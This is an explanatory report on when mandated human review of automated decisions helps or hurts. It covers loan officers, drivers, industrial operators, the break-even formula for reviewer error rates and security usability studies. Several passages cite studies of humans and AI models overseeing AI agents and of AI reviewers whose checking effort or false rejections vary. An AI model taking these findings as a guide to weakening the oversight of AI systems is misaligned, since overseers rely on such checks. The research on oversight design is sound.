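# When requiring a human in the loop makes systems less safe or less appropriate

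## What a human in the loop is and why it is required

A human in the loop is a person who must act or approve before an automated system's output takes effect. Laws, technical standards and company policies often require such a person, or require someone who watches the system and can overrule it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person's job was to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise the consequential act; and to machine learning, where people label data and correct outputs so that a system can learn. This report covers people who oversee a system while it is in use. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that call for human oversight or involvement, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has since added a human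 oversight requirement for high-risk systems.

The term "human in the loop" can describe very different jobs. In a bank, software scores loan applications and proposes refusals, and a loan officer has to sign each refusal before the letter goes out. She has the file and, if the bank allows it, an hour to read it. In a car with automated lane keeping, the person in the driver's seat may be using the on-board screen for something else while the system drives. When the system issues a "transition demand", the screen cuts out and that person has seconds to take over. The UN regulation for these cars, which the automotive data service MarkLines reproduces, also requires that the car be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly. A rule that required only "human oversight" would cover both the officer and the driver, though almost nothing that helps one of them do the job well would help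 the other.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loan officer is in the loop because every refusal goes through her. The driver is on the loop, which means the system acts by itself while a person watches, or is supposed to watch, and can intervene. A person is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody reviews or can change the individual result, as when a company's software rejects job applicants and no one looks at the rejections.

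Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. The first must approve an action before it happens, while the second can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. In practice, the difference matters when the person does nothing. They point out that an older and influential scale of automation levels treats it as one small step, placing "the computer acts if the human approves" next to "the computer acts unless the human vetoes within a set time". Suppose the bank changes its rule so that refusals go out automatically unless the officer objects within the hour. Nobody would notice on an ordinary day, but if she were ill, every refusal would go out, whereas under the old rule none would.

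Writers disagree about who counts as in the loop, which matters when reading a statute. Crootof and her co-authors include anyone who can intervene in a particular decision, even people whom other writers would call on the loop. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on which decisions are being considered. The officer who signs only refusals is in the loop for refusals but out of it for the loans that the software grants. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to object. The driver has a different position for each function, and can influence the emergency braking only by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand.

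Within these arrangements a person can do quite different things:

| Intervention | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Agrees to an output before it takes effect | The output has no effect |
| Monitoring | Watches the system for signs of trouble | The system carries on |
| Override | Cancels or replaces a particular output | The output stands |
| Emergency stop | Halts the system as a whole | The system keeps running |
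| Later appeal | Reconsiders a decision that has already taken effect, usually because the affected person asks | The decision stands |

Monitoring protects nobody unless it leads to action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines oversight as monitoring together with intervening, and includes slower interventions such as escalating a case or retraining the system. An emergency stop helps only if the system has a safe state, meaning a condition in which it causes no further harm once stopped. A car that stops in a live traffic lane may get someone killed, whereas loan software that stops for an afternoon leaves applicants waiting.

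Appeal differs from the rest because the applicant has to start it. For example, the EU's new consumer credit directive gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to judge whether they can repay, as the European Parliament's summary confirms. The right includes an explanation of the assessment, a chance for consumers to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the credit decision, according to an account of the directive on the legal news site Mondaq. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) lists 20 November 2026 as the date from which national rules had to apply. The right does not require a loan officer to sign anything in advance, so the software's decision stands if an applicant does not know about the right or has given up.

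### Four reasons for requiring a person

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a lawmaker might want a human involved. Some are unflattering, such as preserving jobs or showing that the regulator has done something, and others are narrow, such as slowing a system that would otherwise act too fast. Most of the argument over mandates is about four of them: catching errors, assigning responsibility, respecting the person affected, and keeping public trust.

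The most familiar reason to require a human in the loop is to catch errors. Software can get a fact wrong, or be right about people in general but wrong about a particular person. Crootof and colleagues describe a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse them. A physician who knows this can correct the estimate. Reviewers may also correct a bias the software has learned from its data, if they do not share it.

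A person in the loop also gives courts, employers and the public someone to hold responsible. That is fair when the person has the power, information and time to decide, as a doctor does when treating software as one opinion among several. It is less fair when the person had little power to prevent the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone blamed in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Some rules assign responsibility in advance. Under the UN regulation on driver-assistance systems that do not fully take over the driving, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, "the responsibility remains with the driver". Whether drivers can actually carry out that responsibility is an empirical question.

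Another reason to require a human is respect for the person affected by the decision. One view, influential in European law, is that letting a machine make a significant decision about people treats them as objects, reduced to the data about them. The strong form of this argument holds that a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it, which would mean that no improvement in software could ever replace a loan officer. Some scholars reject this form outright, and Tal Zarsky, a law professor, has called it "neo-Luddite". The weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, values the human for being able to listen, take account of circumstances and let the person answer back. If this form is right, a loan officer who never reads the file shows the applicant no respect.

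Public trust depends largely on explanations. People accept an unwelcome decision more readily when somebody can explain it, and many machine-learning systems cannot give an explanation that satisfies the person affected. There is some evidence that human involvement also matters in itself. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which the perceived legitimacy of a legal decision fell as the involvement of AI rose. But it mattered far more whether someone had gathered the data for the decision at hand or a third party had aggregated it. A lawmaker who cared only about trust might therefore do better to regulate the data than to add a reviewer. Perceived legitimacy also measures only how a decision looks, so a reviewer who invents a plausible reason after the fact could raise it as much as one who gives the true reason.

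A reviewer can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. Suppose the loan officer signs every refusal the software proposes, then phones each applicant to explain the outcome kindly. She may build public trust, and a court can see from her signature whom to question, but she catches no errors. If another officer corrects a third of the software's mistakes but never speaks to applicants, decisions become more accurate, yet the applicants don't know he exists and feel that a machine has judged them. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, conclude that the purpose should decide who gets the job. Accuracy calls for someone who knows the subject, transparency for someone who understands how the AI system works, and legal compliance for someone who knows the rules. If a mandate doesn't state its purpose, an employer has no basis for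 choosing a reviewer, and nobody else can tell whether the mandate has worked.

The officer who signs everything is an example of nominal review. The reviewer is there on paper but does not examine the case. Under EU data protection guidelines, quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), an organisation cannot escape the rules on solely automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Meaningful human review needs a trained person with the authority, time and information to change the outcome, and some laws set their own definition of it. Baum and Laux point out that the officer who approves everything is in the loop, because nothing happens without her click, but she oversees nothing. A well-prepared person on the loop might protect applicants better.

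### Three objections and the comparison they need

Critics of mandated oversight make three claims that are easily confused: that the human adds no protection, so the requirement is ineffective; that the human adds risk, so it is harmful; and that human oversight is unsuitable for reasons other than safety, so it is inappropriate. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others. For example, a reviewer who agrees with everything is useless but makes no decision worse, unless an organisation relies on the reviewer and so buys worse software or skips testing it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations may put off proper testing because they expect people to catch the defects.

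Four terms from psychology recur in arguments about ineffective and harmful review:

- Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.
- Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked.
- Habituation is a weakening response to a warning or prompt that a person sees repeatedly.
- Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine has taken over or assisted with it.

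To test whether a human in the loop is ineffective or harmful, one needs to know how the machine does alone, how the human does alone, and how the two do together, all on the same cases. Suppose that out of 1,000 loan applications, the software alone decides 50 wrongly, the officers alone 120, and the officers working with the software 60. A bank whose officers used to decide everything could truthfully say that the combination halved its errors, but a law requiring officers to take part in a process the software could run alone would add ten errors. Gaube and colleagues reserve the word "synergy" for cases in which the pair beats either one alone. They treat it as the most demanding of three standards, the other two being taking over when the system fails and spotting its errors.

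If the pair had also scored 50, the requirement would look merely ineffective. Even that total could be misleading, because the officers might have corrected twenty wrong decisions and spoiled twenty right ones. The average would be the same, but forty applicants would have received different decisions. A false override is a reviewer's rejection of a correct output, and the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. A break-even formula relates the two to the machine's accuracy. Errors also differ in seriousness, since refusing someone who would have repaid and lending to someone who cannot repay harm different people in different ways.

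It is hard to compare a system with and without a human reviewer on the same cases. The state of Michigan used a system called MIDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims, and for a time it accused people and took money from their wages with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these accusations wrong, against 44% where a human reviewer took part. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, but some of it may come from differences between the cases that reached a reviewer and those that did not. The percentages also don't show how reviewers would have done without seeing the system's accusation. And an error rate of 44% is still bad, even though it is lower than the rate for MIDAS alone.

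Sometimes the right answer is unknown. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it cannot count its wrongful refusals directly. In other cases, critics assert harm without measuring it. Dinstein and Kim give no figures for their argument that continuous human intervention in software that cleans up photographs by fixed criteria would probably cause more errors than it prevents, though that seems likely.

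To support the claim that a human is inappropriate, we need to compare the same three arrangements, but by what happens to the people involved, such as the applicant, the driver and the reviewer. Human oversight of conversations between patients and a health chatbot may catch dangerous advice, but it also means that a stranger reads what the patients wrote. Content moderators who check what software has flagged spend their days looking at violence and child abuse, and the European Data Protection Supervisor notes that they often do so without mental health support. In both examples, the reviewer might improve accuracy and the arrangement could still be wrong. Crootof and colleagues observe that a regulator may also want a person involved for reasons unrelated to performance. Proof that reviewers raise the error rate doesn't refute a rule of that kind, but it does show how many errors the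 rule adds, in this case ten more wrong decisions in every thousand. Someone then has to argue that a hearing from a human being is worth those extra errors to the applicants affected by them.

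## How adding a reviewer can raise the error rate

The loan officers who added ten errors to every thousand decisions may have been diligent and competent. They might have corrected 20 of the software's mistakes but changed 30 of its correct decisions to wrong ones. A reviewer raises the error rate whenever she introduces more mistakes than she corrects. Research on industrial control rooms explains why even a competent person may catch so few.

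### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer runs things and a human operator stands by. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of the job as he can. The operator is left with the hard parts that the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

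The operator also loses practice. Experienced operators move a plant from one output level to another smoothly and with few adjustments, while novices overshoot and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert may be a novice again after years of watching a computer run the plant. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Yet the operator has to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Researchers have since measured this kind of deskilling in hospitals.

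Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

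Bainbridge's most serious point is that checking the computer's decisions is an impossible task for the operator. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, using more information in less time. The operator cannot redo the calculation as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator's judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

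Bainbridge's paper mostly argues from other people's studies and gives no error rates. One study it cites, by A. R. Ephrath, bears directly on mandated review. The system performed worse with computer help than without it, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. But Bainbridge's source was a conference talk, so the finding is hard to assess. She thought the most reliable systems, which seldom need a person, might need the largest investment in training one, and she did not conclude that operators should be removed. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) defends operators more strongly, arguing that engineers treat variation in human performance as a liability even though training, procedures and automation would hardly ever work without it.

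### Fitts's list

An obvious remedy is to give people and machines the work that each does best. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University tried to set out that division for air traffic control, listing eleven abilities. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from examples to a general rule, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Some entries are now out of date, as the psychologists expected when they warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build.

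Even a more accurate list would compare abilities one at a time and wrongly assume that they don't change once the work is divided. Suppose a bank gives routine applications to its software and unusual ones to an officer with good judgement. She acquired that judgement by handling thousands of routine applications, which she no longer sees and her successor will never have seen. Bainbridge objected that the list approach considers neither how person and computer work together nor how to maintain the operator's skill and motivation. Crootof and her co-authors, writing about law, call the same mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after "men are better at, machines are better at".

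Fitts and his fellow psychologists anticipated much of this in the chapter that contains their list. They warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand. They also advised great caution about assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it fails, since they won't know what happened in the minutes before the failure. For safety, they recommended having machines monitor people instead and block dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same airspace. They presented the weakness of human monitors as a hypothesis that still needed testing in real workplaces.

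### The break-even error rate

Let p be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate and f her false override rate. After review, two kinds of error remain: machine errors that she let through, p(1 − c), and correct outputs that she overturned, (1 − p)f. Together they give

remaining error rate = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Review lowers the error rate only if this total is smaller than p, which means that the errors she removes, pc, must exceed the errors she adds, (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

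p > f / (c + f)

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and overturns 5% of correct ones, and she checks 1,000 cases from a mediocre machine and 1,000 from a good one.

| Per 1,000 cases | Machine wrong in 10% | Machine wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors she catches | 60 | 12 |
| Errors she lets through | 40 | 8 |
| Correct outputs she overturns | 45 | 49 |
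| Errors after review | 85 | 57 |

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a machine's errors but also overturns 5% of its correct outputs. She lowers a mediocre machine's error rate from 10% to 8.5%, but raises a good machine's from 2% to 5.7%, because the good machine gives her fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to overturn. She adds more errors than she removes whenever the machine's own error rate is below 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. Training her to catch more errors would not solve the problem with the good machine. If she caught all 20 of its errors in 1,000 outputs, she would still overturn 49 correct ones. With a catch rate of 60%, she would have to overturn fewer than about 1.2% of its correct outputs to avoid raising its error rate.

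Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove a simpler version for a reviewer whose accuracy is given as a single number. Sending her a group of cases raises accuracy only if she is more accurate on those cases than the model. They tested this on a program that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They calculated that review would start to raise accuracy when the reviewer was right more than 93% of the time, and in the test this happened somewhere between 90% and 95%.

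Even when software is accurate overall, a reviewer can reduce errors if she sees only the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the software can pick out 100 doubtful cases that contain 15 of its 20 errors. Its error rate in that group is 15%, well above the break-even rate. The reviewer catches nine errors and spoils about four correct outputs, so the total for the thousand cases falls from 20 to about 15. If a rule sent her all 1,000 cases, the same reviewer would introduce more errors than she caught.

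In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models the same 3,957 questions of the sort that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Panels of three people, working without AI help, were right where the model Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and wrong where it was right on 15.5%. Giving the panels the final say on every question would therefore lower accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%, even though picking the correct answer whenever either the panel or the model had it would raise accuracy to 78%.

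### Costs and delay

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that a false override does one unit of harm and a missed error does ten. Without review, the good machine's 20 errors per thousand cases do 200 units of harm. With review, the eight missed errors do 80 units and the 49 false overrides do 49, for a total of 129. Review is worth having here, even though it nearly triples the number of errors.

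If a missed error does k times as much harm as a false override, the break-even point becomes f/(kc + f). With k at ten, it drops from 7.7% to about 0.8%, and with k at one half, it rises to about 14%. People on different sides of a decision may set k differently. A bank may lose a little interest from a wrongful refusal while the applicant loses a house, so a review that wastes the bank's money could still be well worth it to applicants.

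Review also takes time and delays the decision in every case, including those the machine got right. In the example, review saves 71 units per thousand cases, or 0.071 per case, before subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time and the delay. If a false override costs €100, those two costs together must be less than about €7 a case. That may be easy for a loan that can wait until the afternoon, but it is much harder when each hour of delay causes harm.

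The relative harm of each kind of error also affects which outputs are worth reviewing. Yu and colleagues assigned a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day on the river, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer never errs, a prediction that the water is safe is worth reviewing when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong. For a prediction of dangerous warmth, the threshold is 33%. They chose the penalties for illustration, but any large gap between the penalties for the two kinds of error would also put the thresholds far apart.

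### When the reviewer has seen the answer

One common argument for pairing people with machines relies on multiplying their failure rates. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) imagines a laboratory researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. The researcher misses 20% and the assistant 30%, so together they should miss 30% of 20%, or 6%. This holds if the researcher is no more likely to miss a hazard when the assistant has missed it too. Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but argues that an AI used as an extra check mostly fails for different reasons than a tired human does. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which caused all the harm in the example of the good machine.

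Errors can coincide because some cases are hard for everybody. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are difficult for AI too. Errors can also coincide because the researcher reads "no hazards found" and looks less carefully. This can do more harm than shared difficulty. If the hazards are merely hard for both, the researcher still spots 80% of them, so the pair can't miss more than 20%. But if she stops looking for anything the assistant hasn't flagged, the pair misses 30%, which is more than she would have missed alone.

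Shi and colleagues found that on questions Sonnet got wrong, unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time, while panels that had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. On questions Sonnet got right, the assisted panels did 7.3 points better. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, so anyone looking only at the average would have missed the loss of useful corrections. The researchers caution that their comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the difference. They also found that human and model errors were less correlated (0.41) than the errors of two different AI models (0.60), which favours human reviewers as the more independent second opinion.

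A reviewer may not realise how little independence she has from the machine. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the machine's agreement as separate confirmation when both have relied partly on the same evidence, so she counts that evidence twice. For example, a loan officer and a program that both use the same credit report will often agree, and their agreement should reassure the officer much less than it probably does.

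Nuclear safety analysts have a standard correction for a related problem, in which one human action influences the next. Yang and Park explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the THERP method adjusts the failure probability of a later action according to its dependence on an earlier one, on a five-level scale from zero to complete. The scale wasn't designed for AI recommendations, but a reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first should not be rated at zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that she record her own judgement before seeing it. That should protect her independence, but it requires her to do the whole task herself.

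### The time available to intervene

The formula assumes that the reviewer finishes her review, but someone on the loop may not have time to. She has to detect that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it before the harm occurs. If harm follows a failure within ten seconds and those steps take four, five, two and one seconds, she is two seconds late, and her catch rate for such failures is zero however good her judgement is.

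Even a simple response takes longer than people tend to imagine. Fitts cites an experiment in which pilots were blindfolded and disoriented in the air, then suddenly shown their instruments and required to level the aircraft. Although they knew a problem was coming, they took an average of 1.55 seconds just to begin moving the controls. Understanding a complicated system can take far longer. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called from other work by an alarm has no such preparation.

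Her advice depended on how quickly someone or something must respond to a failure. If the plant can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down. If it can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Between these extremes, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised on a realistic simulator. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would automate it. That works only if the system is safe once shut down, which an aircraft in flight is not.

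Average times can make a plan look safer than it is. Suppose operators need 40 seconds on average and have 60 on average. If the two times are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 15 and 10 seconds, operators will be too late about 13% of the time. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) makes this criticism of single-number estimates in nuclear safety, because they can hide differences between crews and plant conditions. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe American regulators' method, which compares the whole range of times.

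Reviewers in an approval queue have limited time for each decision, even outside emergencies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the median time reviewers take with the time they have. If a competent reviewer needs more time than is available, the action does not belong in an approval queue, and the designers should instead set limits within which the machine may act alone.

### Human review as a computation

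A reviewer with plenty of time may still make no difference, because the system never uses what she knows. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, give a way to describe this, using a device from the mathematical theory of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the human is the oracle. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the option to stop the machine doesn't count. The authors distinguish three arrangements by the number of real queries:

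- Trivial monitoring has none. The person can stop the machine but cannot change what it computes. Its output depends only on its input, which makes it what mathematicians call a total function.
- Endpoint action has exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, which solves a problem by turning it into a single question for the oracle.
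- Involved interaction has more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can keep asking and use each answer to choose its next question.

Their example is a route planner. It might offer a driver a single route to accept or reject, or let her choose among the fastest, the most economical and the most reliable. It might also ask why she is travelling and what she has to carry, and then suggest that she take the train instead.

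The scheme is useful for spotting nominal review. If an officer sees only a credit score and refuses everyone below a cut-off, the software could do her step. She seems to be making the final choice, but Chiodo and colleagues would class her as a trivial monitor. They want the law to require at least endpoint action in high-stakes settings, and preferably involved interaction, which gives a person more chances to contribute knowledge and notice problems. They admit that after a long exchange between person and machine, it may be impossible to work out whose input caused a bad result.

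More interaction does not guarantee fewer errors, because every extra question is also a chance to get something wrong. The scheme describes what a person and a machine could work out together, but it models the person as a mathematical oracle, which answers instantly and never gets tired. It doesn't include how often a person catches the machine's errors or wrongly overrides its correct answers. The paper acknowledges that people are not oracles, since twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ (over a million) options, which nobody could manage. The word "trivial" also doesn't suit a stop button, which in some systems is the most important protection a person can provide.

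Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five categories to cover what the mathematics leaves out. Only one concerns the reviewer's own shortcomings (fatigue, automation bias or lack of courage). The other four are the AI, the workflow (for instance, when the reviewer has too little time, power or support), the interface between person and machine, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws.

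The paper applies its list of failure categories to the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, which involved an alarm system but no AI. French practice was that a person had to confirm a fire before anyone called the fire brigade. The alarm showed the word "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job and unsupervised. He sent a guard on what should have been a six-minute climb to the attic, but the guard went up into the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who did not answer at first. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than half an hour after the first alarm. Human confirmation was meant to prevent false call-outs, which do little harm, but it prolonged the most harmful kind of error, failing to respond to a real fire. The case shows how failures in several categories can add up, but a handful of cases chosen because they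 went wrong cannot show how common each category is.

### What has to be measured

For all of these models, the machine's error rate has to be measured on the cases it will actually face, and the catch and false override rates have to be measured on reviewers who have seen its output and have a normal workload. Experimenters have measured both reviewer rates for people checking machine advice. The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong output produces a right one. That is true of a yes-or-no decision, but a doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis may replace it with another, and this should not count as a catch.

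The worked example held the reviewer's two rates fixed while the machine improved, which probably overstates how well she would do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points to evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. If her catch rate fell from 60% to 30% with the better machine, she would leave 63 errors per thousand instead of 57, and her break-even point would rise to about 14%. She might also have good reason to check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer checked almost everything or almost nothing, switching near that point. People may switch less sharply, but they also have reasons to save effort when they expect to find nothing.

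The false override rate can also change on its own. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers that saw a record of how the work was done rejected 21 percentage points more of the correct work, while still catching nearly all the errors. An evaluation that measured only caught errors would have missed this increase. Whether human reviewers would react the same way is an open question.

Planting known faults among the real cases, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends, measures how many faults a reviewer catches. Bainbridge warned against a cruder version, in which the computer itself is made to fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted faults also don't measure false overrides, which requires cases known to be correct. It is easier to count how often a reviewer overrules the machine, and if the machine is known to make mistakes, a count of zero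 shows that the reviewer isn't catching them. A higher count proves much less, because the overrides may be wrong. The reviewer of the good machine overrules it 61 times in a thousand cases, which might look like diligence to an auditor, but the machine was right in 49 of those cases.

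## Deciding whether to rely on people for security tasks

Computer security researchers met these problems in the 1990s, when software left many security decisions to users. When a browser could not confirm a website's identity, it showed a certificate error, and the user had to decide whether to continue. Websites relied on users to choose passwords that attackers couldn't guess. Early anti-virus programs prompted users to decide what to do about every virus detected. Users also had to spot phishing, in which a criminal imitates a bank's emails or website to collect passwords.

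These users were in a worse position than a loan officer, whose job is to judge applications. They had come to read email or buy something, and the security question interrupted them. *The Psychology of Security* (West, 2008) explains why they often chose badly. The secure choice takes time and effort immediately, while its reward is that nothing bad happens. A bad choice may have no consequences for months, or ever, so users learn little from experience. West counted nine steps across six windows to share a folder with a chosen group in Windows Vista.

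### Why Johnny Can't Encrypt

*Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) tested whether an attractive, conventional interface was enough to make security software usable. Whitten and Tygar called software usable if people reliably know which security tasks they need to do, can work out how to do them, don't make dangerous errors, and are comfortable enough to keep using it. They chose PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email, because its interface was good by the standards of the time. Each PGP user has a public key and a private key. The sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, and the recipient decrypts it with their own private key.

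The twelve participants were experienced email users, but none could explain the difference between public and private keys. Each played a political campaign coordinator and had to send the candidate's secret itinerary to five team members in a signed and encrypted email. They had 90 minutes and could use the manuals. The experimenter replied as the team members, for example to complain that a message was unreadable.

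Only four of the twelve participants managed to send the whole team a message it could decrypt, and two of those four needed fairly explicit hints. Seven participants at first encrypted the message with their own public keys, so the team could not read it. Another created a new pair of keys for each team member. Three sent the secret unencrypted while exploring the program. Two of them noticed immediately, but the third seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted the message automatically. Noticing this kind of error doesn't undo it, because an attacker may already have read the message.

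Whitten and Tygar tested only twelve novices on one program, and they were looking for severe problems rather than measuring a failure rate, so their results cannot show how often the public would fail. The test was easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the instructions told participants to encrypt, which they would otherwise have had to think of themselves. People also had difficulty with software newer than PGP 5.0. In a 2015 test of Mailvelope, a program that works inside webmail, nine pairs of participants failed, and BuzzFeed News reported that only one of those pairs managed to exchange public keys.

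Whitten and Tygar wanted better interfaces and thought automation could solve only part of the problem. Software might secure a communication channel by itself, but users would still have to specify which files they wanted to share. Designers therefore needed a way to decide which tasks to leave to people.

### Cranor's framework

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) advised designers to keep people out of the loop whenever possible. Software is generally more accurate and predictable than people, and it doesn't get tired or bored. By 2008 many anti-virus programs were repairing or isolating infected files without asking, which spared inexperienced users a decision they had no good way to make.

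Cranor gave several reasons why people would still do some tasks. A person may know whether an email attachment is suspicious in context, or how to apply a policy with too many special cases to program. Full automation can also be too restrictive, expensive or slow. Some tasks are physical, such as taking a smartcard out of its reader before walking away. Her example of recognising faces in a crowd is now out of date, as are parts of Fitts's list.

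She proposed a process of four steps:

1. Identify every point at which security depends on a person.
2. Try to automate those tasks, wholly or partly, for instance by replacing a question with a good default setting.
3. Identify how people are likely to fail at the tasks that remain, using studies of real users where possible.
4. Reduce those failures with clearer warnings, training, reminders or tools that detect mistakes.

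The designer then repeats the steps. In the first round she might reject an automatic method because it makes mistakes, and later learn that people do the task even worse. Cranor recommends reconsidering the automatic method then.

For the third step, Cranor adapted a model from research on warnings. The model follows a message from its source to a person and then to an action. The message may be a warning, a notice, a status indicator, training or a policy, and it may be passive, like a small icon, or active, like a page that blocks the user. The person has to notice it, pay attention for long enough, understand it and learn what to do. With training or a policy, the person must also remember it later and recognise when it applies. Distractions or an attacker can interfere with the message, and the person may lack the motivation or the ability to act on it.

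Even someone who gets that far can fail. Cranor borrows a distinction between mistakes, lapses and slips. Opening an attachment because it came from a friend is a mistake if a worm on the friend's computer sent it. Forgetting a step is a lapse, and pressing the wrong button is a slip. A user may also be unable to tell whether an action worked, like the participant who thought PGP had encrypted his message.

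One of Cranor's two case studies is an organisation's password policy. A typical policy requires long passwords with several kinds of character and a different password for each system, and forbids writing them down or sharing them. The first step of the process is therefore to list what the policy asks of people: they must create passwords, remember them and keep them secret. In the second step, the organisation could have software generate random passwords, but people would struggle to remember them. It could instead reduce the number of passwords, with a secure password vault or a single sign-on that opens several systems. The third step applies the model to whatever people still have to do:

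| Part of the model | What the designer asks | Cranor's answer for passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Is this the right kind of message? | It is a policy, sometimes with training or reminders |
| Impediments | What might distract people or block the message? | They want to create a password quickly and get into the system |
| Personal variables | Who are the users, and what do they know? | They range from novices to security experts |
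| Intentions | Do they believe the message and want to act on it? | Often not, because the rules are inconvenient and sharing helps people work together |
| Capabilities | Can they do what it requires? | They can create a suitable password but cannot memorise many |
| Delivery | Do they notice the message and read it? | Most have read the usual advice at least once |
| Processing | Do they understand it and know what to do? | Most do |
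| Application | Do they remember it and know when it applies? | Generally yes, and they probably know when they are breaking the rules |
| Behaviour | Do they succeed, and could an attacker predict what they do? | They succeed, but many build passwords from well-known phrases |

The most serious failure is one of capability, because people cannot remember that many passwords. An organisation that ordered more training would be explaining rules its staff already understood. In the fourth step, Cranor recommends single sign-on or other ways of logging in. She also suggests asking whether frequent compulsory password changes are worth it, since people who can't remember the latest password break other rules. Explaining the reasons for the policy may help motivate people to follow it, and software can steer them away from predictable passwords.

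Her other case study looks at browsers that warn users about suspected phishing sites but let them continue anyway. One participant in a user study reasoned that the site "couldn't be that bad" if the browser still offered that option. Cranor suggests that blocking suspicious sites completely might be better if the detector has few enough false alarms and the danger is great enough. At the time, browser makers believed they had to offer an override.

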